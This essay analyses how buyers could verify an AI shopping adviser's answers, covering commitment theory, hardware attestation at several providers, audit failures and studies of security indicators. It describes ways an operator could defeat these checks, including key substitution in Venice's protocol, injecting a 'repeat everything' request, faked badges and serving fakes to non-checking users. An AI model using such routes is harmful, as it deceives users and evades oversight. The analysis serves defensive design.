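But a change aimed at one product in 10,000 would escape the same test 97% of the time, so someone still has to read the new code. Each real update also needs fresh test cases, because a shop tested repeatedly on the same cases can adjust the adviser until it passes.

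### A buyer who sees only the overall rate

Commitment may need less than this. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a receiver who can't see the sender's rule but can see how often the sender uses each message, much as anyone can look up how many A grades a university gives. The sender can depart from its announced rule only in ways that leave those frequencies unchanged.

Their example is a used-car dealer with the same 30% of good cars and the same 3/7 rule. The dealer values a sale at 2, a good car left unsold at 1 and a bad car left unsold at 0. Out of 1,000 cars, the rule passes 600, which is worth 1,200 to the dealer. The dealer could instead fail all 300 good cars and pass 600 bad ones. Buyers would still see a 60% pass rate, but the total value to the dealer would rise to 1,500 because it would also keep the good cars. Buyers foresee this, and no car sells. The same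 swap undermines every other rule that would persuade anyone to buy.

A school that places graduates with employers has the opposite incentive. It gains 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one, so it would lose money by swapping them, and the 3/7 rule holds without further enforcement.

The vacuum cleaner shop falls exactly between these cases. So far it has earned the same on every sale, and Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. A shop that had to keep its overall recommendation rate at 60% could therefore sell 600 products per 1,000 with no TEE and no test, but it would follow the rule only because it had nothing to gain by breaking it. If it earned $25 on a bad cleaner and $20 on a good one, recommending bad cleaners in place of good ones would bring in an extra $1,500 per 1,000 products, and the shop would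 break the rule. If it instead earned $20 on either kind but had to refund a quarter of the bad cleaners, losing its $20 on each, the same swap would lose it $1,500, so it would have a reason to keep the rule.

For AI reports, the totals are hard to see. A buyer sees one free-text answer, and nobody publishes how many answers amounted to a recommendation. The shop could also lower the rate artificially by asking its own adviser about products it doesn't sell. An attested program that counts recommendations, once per product on sale, would solve both problems without test cases. Buyers would still have to know what share of the products are good. If only 20% are good, a 60% recommendation rate means the adviser recommends at least two bad products for every good one. The totals also reveal little when there are few products, and Lin and Liu's results carry over only approximately, and only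 when there are many.

The overall rate is also a check on an attested test. If the adviser recommends all good products and 37.3% of bad ones, it should recommend about 56% of the shop's range. A rate of 75% would mean that the test cases don't resemble the shop's products, the products are better than buyers think, or the shop is giving the adviser slanted documents.

### Which senders want to be bound

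Kamenica and Lin prove that a sender generally gains from commitment exactly when its best rule is random, which has an awkward consequence for buyers. They apply the theorem to a school that grades students on several attributes, some of which matter to nobody. If the school gains from committing to a grading policy, it would prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in everything that matters.

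The 3/7 rule treats equally bad cleaners differently, which is just as unfair when the adviser picks among them at random as when it picks by the colour of the casing. An average error rate would not reveal this. But a shop with a strong attestation does not necessarily have such a policy, since full disclosure also does better than cheap talk.

Kamenica and Lin also ask how often commitment makes no difference. If the receiver has |A| possible actions, and sender and receiver have preferences drawn at random, commitment has no value in a share of cases that is at least

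1 / |A|^|A|

and approaches this figure as the number of states grows. With two actions the share is a quarter, and with three it is 1/27, or about 4%. So with a yes-or-no decision and many possible states, ordinary talk does as well as commitment in about a quarter of cases, typically because the two sides want similar things.

To apply the theorem to a particular shop, an analyst only has to find the best committed rule and check whether it needs randomness. Computers can find that rule quickly, whereas finding the best outcome of cheap talk can be intractable. But the analyst must know what the shop earns from each product, and an AI operator's advertising deals are often secret. The theorem may also overstate how much operators would pay for commitment, because it compares commitment with cheap talk, and many operators can also rely on a reputation or some hard evidence.

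### Binding rules that stay secret

A shop may be willing to follow a rule but not to publish it, because competitors could copy it and suppliers could write product pages to exploit it. Canetti and colleagues show that their sealed-price scheme extends to any set of rules, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that the designer can prove in advance that the hidden rules have certain properties.

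One of their examples is close to the 3/7 rule. A seller commits to a hidden number s and must make an event happen with probability s/H, while the buyer learns only whether it happened. The seller seals a random number, the buyer sends another, and the protocol combines them bit by bit, so the result is random if at least one of them chose their number at random. The event happens if the result is below s, and the seller proves that it made this comparison correctly.

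With H = 1,024, the shop could prove, without revealing s, that s is at most 438, which caps the probability just under 3/7. It could then prove for each bad cleaner that it had made a fair draw. The buyer wouldn't need a 300-case test, because she would know the limit exactly.

The scheme fails for the shop at its first step because the buyer can't check the input. The input is whether the cleaner is bad, which the shop knows and the buyer doesn't. In an auction, the input is the buyer's own bid, which she knows. The shop can enter every cleaner as good, recommend them all, and prove truthfully that it followed the rule. The scheme would work if an independent laboratory signed a verdict on each cleaner, but a buyer who could see those verdicts would have little use for the shop's advice.

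The method also needs a mathematically precise property, such as "the adviser recommends at most 112 of these 300 cleaners", because "the adviser doesn't mislead people" is too vague to prove. Canetti and colleagues chose auctions partly because economists agree on which of their properties matter. Their auction examples can run on a smartwatch, but proofs about language models take far more computation. At the speed and price of Solberg's prover for a 32-billion-parameter model, a single test of 300 cases, each 4,096 tokens long, would take just under eight hours and cost only about $19.

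## Whether ordinary people can check the answers they receive

In the example so far, the vacuum cleaner buyer's browser has done all the checking. The most basic check is confirming which program a cloud AI service is running. When Apple launched its attested AI service in 2024, there was no widely deployed way for a device or browser to do this, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. A few companies have since built such checks into their own apps.

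### What a full check involves

| Step | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|
| Get the evidence for this answer | Software, if the service supplies the evidence |
| Verify the signatures, nonce, firmware version and debug setting | Software, following rules that a specialist has written |
| Find the reference value | Software, from a list that the user has reason to trust |
| Confirm that the published source code produces that value | Software, if the build is reproducible; otherwise a specialist has to examine the finished program |
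| Judge whether the code does what it should | People, perhaps with an AI model's help |

The first three steps take seconds at most, so a browser could do them for every answer. The last two can take days, but one competent person can do them for everybody who uses the same version. The buyer choosing a vacuum cleaner won't read the source code herself, so she has to rely on someone else who has read it.

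Programmers make mistakes even in the easy steps. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* includes a complete sample program that requests an attestation from Venice's server and reports success if the reply is marked "verified" and contains the right nonce. The program never checks the processor's signature, so it relies on Venice's own claim for what attestation should prove. The same page advises developers not to trust that mark and to check Intel's statement themselves.

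Before launch, Trail of Bits found subtler mistakes that Meta had made in WhatsApp's AI features. The app read the server's firmware version from the attestation instead of from AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The attestations also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its attestation indefinitely. In both cases, the app would have reported a successful check. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and did not fix eight minor ones.

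### Which software an app accepts

Apple's devices encrypt each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in a public log can read it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, latest version October 2026) describes a similar system, in which the app compares the server's measurements with a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. Meta also logs model weights, which most such services leave out, so a change of model should leave a public trace.

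The journal app solstone has no such log. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the expected measurements are part of the app's open-source code. Its maker, sol pbc, therefore can't change them without visibly sending every user a new release. If a check fails, the app sends nothing. The drawback is that updates take time. In November, sol pbc introduced a server image that fixed two security flaws, but the old image keeps running while users update, and even an updated app may connect to the old one.

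The company also publishes a list of known gaps. Nobody outside the company has audited the design or rebuilt the image. The company controls all the keys that sign its public records, and the app doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

Cohere's business customers run a proxy on their own premises that forwards their requests only if the measurements are right. Customers can also see a verification badge in Cohere's app. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to release the full serving software as open source so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. A hospital can pay someone to run the proxy and read the audits, but an ordinary shopper can't.

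### Trusting the supplier of the app

Anyone who lets an app do the checking has to trust whoever wrote the app. Apple supplies the phone, the checking software and the list of approved servers. This didn't change in June 2026, when Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. However, the components on Google's cloud that are most able to leak users' data need attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors.

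Outsiders find it hard to verify Apple's checking software. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to switch off a Mac's built-in protections and reverse-engineer the software, because outsiders can't rebuild it from the source code Apple has released. They found that Apple's devices do use the published protocol, with some deviations. The published server code checks the signature on a user's access token, but the running service accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. This didn't defeat the attestation, but anyone who had read only the source code would have wrongly concluded that the service rejected such tokens.

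Apple's devices also decide in the background whether to send a request to the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues found that the devices don't notify the user, and that no setting keeps all requests on the device. Users who know that a log exists can look at it afterwards. WhatsApp shows when it uses the cloud service, and in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised an in-app record of each request, the data shared and how the app set up the connection.

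The vacuum cleaner buyer needs a checker that doesn't come from the shop. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes two ways to check a service such as Venice. A web page can run a script in the browser, or the user can install a proxy. The script is more convenient, but the shop's server could send one visitor a different script that always reports success. A proxy from someone other than the shop avoids this risk. Bednar wrote one for Venice. Juraj (2026), in a post signed only with a first name, warns that another program with the same name doesn't verify attestations properly.

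### Answers that lose their proof

A signature covers the exact text of an answer. If the buyer copies the answer into a message to her sister, the signature normally isn't copied with it. Even if she sends both, the check fails if the messaging app has changed a quotation mark. Venice keeps its signatures on a server, where a client can use a request's ID to fetch the signature. The sister has only the text, so she can't look up the signature without the request's ID.

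Quoting only part of an answer causes a worse problem. Suppose the certified adviser writes that a vacuum cleaner has excellent suction but a motor that often fails. A shop that sells it can print "excellent suction" on the product page under the certifier's logo. The quoted words are genuine, but a reader can't tell what the shop left out.

A link to the complete signed record would solve both problems if the reader's software followed it and checked the signature. But the record would have to contain everything the model received, which might include the shop's secret prompt or private details about the buyer.

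Photographs and videos have the same weakness. The C2PA standard attaches signed information about a file's origin, but websites often remove or ignore it. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with this information to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

### What people notice and understand

Research on older security signals suggests that people won't notice when an attestation is missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija, Ozment and Fischer asked 67 bank customers to do routine tasks on their bank's website. When the researchers removed the signs of a secure connection, such as the padlock, nobody withheld a password. They then removed a picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise the real site. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their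 passwords.

Browsers also used to display a company's name if a certificate authority had verified its legal identity. Jackson, Simon, Tan and Barth tested this in 2007 by asking 27 people to sort real websites from fake ones. The names didn't help them detect the attacks. Some of the fake sites displayed a picture of a browser window with the right signals. A shop could fake an attestation badge just as easily. Participants who had read a help page about the signals were more likely to judge any site genuine, including the fakes.

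Google later ran a far larger experiment in its Chrome browser. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) reported that removing the company name from the address bar left most measures of users' behaviour unchanged. Google removed the name from Chrome's address bar that year.

A signal can also be accurate and still mislead. In 2017, for under $200 in total, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc, like the well-known payments company, and obtained a valid certificate for it. A browser's padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and fraudulent sites can have one. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, after finding that only 11% of participants in a study understood exactly what it meant.

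Encrypted messengers require more effort from their users. To confirm that nobody is intercepting their messages, two people have to compare a "safety number" on both phones. In a 2016 study of Signal by Schröder, Huber, Wind and Rottermanner, 21 of 28 computer science students failed to do this correctly. A year later, Vaziripour and colleagues tested 36 pairs of people on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. Only 14% completed the comparison after hearing about the threats. Once the researchers had also explained why the comparison mattered, 79% did so, but shoppers are unlikely to get such coaching.

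A hash is even harder to compare by eye. In 2016, Dechand and colleagues asked 1,047 people to compare pairs of similar codes. Participants missed about 10% of the mismatches when the codes were strings of hexadecimal digits, the usual way to display a hash, and about 3% when the codes were sentences.

Warnings that interrupt people work better than signals they have to look for. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined over 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the full-page malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox. But they ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, so a warning's design and how often it is a false alarm probably matter a great deal. solstone and Cohere's proxy go further and refuse to connect. The buyer's browser could likewise hide an unattested recommendation until she asks to see it.

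The closest comparison to an attestation badge may be a label that shows where a picture came from. Feng and colleagues tested such labels on 595 people in the United States and Britain in 2023. The labels often made people doubt deceptive pictures, as intended. But when a label was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest pictures. Participants confused whether the information about a picture's origin was reliable with whether the picture was true. Someone hiring a cleaner could make the same mistake with a "verified AI" badge, and take proof that a particular model wrote the recommendation as proof that the cleaner is good.

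### Volunteers and the flaw in Venice

Few people compare safety numbers, so it makes sense for someone else to check for them. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, by Meunier and Galicer, describes how Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's distribution of its users' public keys. Users of an attested AI service need similar help, but reviewing the service's code takes more judgment than auditing a list of keys.

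Volunteers do most of this work for the smaller services. Miller knows of no bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, that covers any of these services. He runs a dashboard that tests about twenty providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the providers claim. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published reviews of dozens of NEAR AI's software images. It also noticed the missing password there before November's break-in.

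Venice's system had a publicly visible flaw. To encrypt an answer, the machine in the TEE needs the user's public key. This key travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's own server rewrites every time. An employee or intruder could therefore substitute their own key and read the answer. They could also change the answer and re-encrypt it with the user's real key, since anyone who has a public key can encrypt with it. A client would detect this only if it also checked the signature on the answer, which Venice's sample program doesn't do.

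A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November 2026. KTibow added that Venice or Phala, which runs the TEEs, could read the whole conversation by inserting a request to repeat everything said so far. According to Miller, four volunteer reviews since March, one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw in the same code. If each review had a 50% chance of finding it and the reviews were independent, all four would miss it only one time in 16. But reviewers who ask similar questions tend to overlook the same things.

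The reviews were still useful. Bednar found that the machine receiving the encrypted prompts ran a development version of its operating software, and that the attestation couldn't show whether somebody had installed a key for remote access. If the next machine in the chain failed its check, the first machine recorded the failure but still sent the prompt on. But in August, Juraj had concluded that Venice itself couldn't read users' prompts, and KTibow's finding contradicts that conclusion.

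AI models can help audit the code. Bednar used Qwen 3.8-Max during the audit and Claude Opus 5 to verify the results, and still missed the flaw. Newer models may do better, and a buyer could ask her own AI assistant to read the code, but she would then have to trust the assistant.

Volunteers also tend to look for leaks rather than substitute models. Juraj leaves unmeasured model weights off the list of faults, on the grounds that a substitute model gives worse answers but leaks nothing. Unmeasured weights may still be the most important fault for the vacuum cleaner buyer.

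### How many buyers have to check

Buyers who don't check may still benefit from those who do. Suppose the shop runs the certified adviser but replaces each warning against a cleaner with a recommendation that carries a fake badge. Buyers who check the signature ignore the fake, and the others buy the cleaner.

If nothing else happens, the shop has no reason to stop, even if 99% of buyers check. The checkers wouldn't have bought the cleaner after an honest warning either, so the shop loses nothing by trying. Checkers deter the shop only if they can make it pay for being caught. Let q be the share of buyers who check and L the amount the shop loses when one of them exposes it. At $20 a sale, faking pays if

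20 × (1 − q) > q × L

| What the shop loses if exposed | Share of buyers who must check to deter it |
|---|---|
| $200 | 9% |
| $2,000 | 1% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 0.01% |

A well-known retailer might therefore behave even if only one buyer in 10,000 checked.

These figures assume that everyone who detects a fake reports it and that others believe the report. If only one checker in 50 reports it, the last row rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. The buyer may also have trouble proving her case, because without a signature she has no evidence that the shop sent the text, and the shop can say that she made up the text or lost the signature. Browsers could instead report failed checks automatically to reveal patterns. If 0.1% of an honest shop's answers fail for innocent reasons, 10,000 checked answers should produce about ten failures. A shop that fakes 1% of its answers would produce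 about 110, but one that fakes a single answer in 10,000 would be impossible to distinguish from an honest shop.

Deterrence also depends on the shop not knowing who checks. If the shop can tell groups of buyers apart, it can send fakes only to the group that checks least, so deterrence depends on the share of buyers who check in that group. Browsers, for example, normally tell every website their name. Suppose one browser, which 30% of buyers use, checks attestations automatically, and only one in 100,000 of the other buyers has installed a checker. The shop can show honest answers to the 30% and fakes to everyone else, and can expect to make about $2 million before anyone exposes it, even though nearly a third of all buyers check.

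Requesting an attestation can also reveal who is checking. If only careful buyers send a nonce before asking their question, the shop can answer them honestly and mislead everyone else. This matters less if every client requests the evidence, even if some never check it. Apple and Meta also route requests through an outside relay that hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to single anyone out. A shop can identify customers from their accounts and past orders, so to avoid this its adviser would have to answer before they log in.

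A consumer organisation could protect the remaining buyers by posing as them. It could save every answer it received through ordinary accounts and browsers that don't check signatures, then verify the signatures on another machine. The shop would then risk exposure even if it faked answers only for customers who seemed least likely to check.
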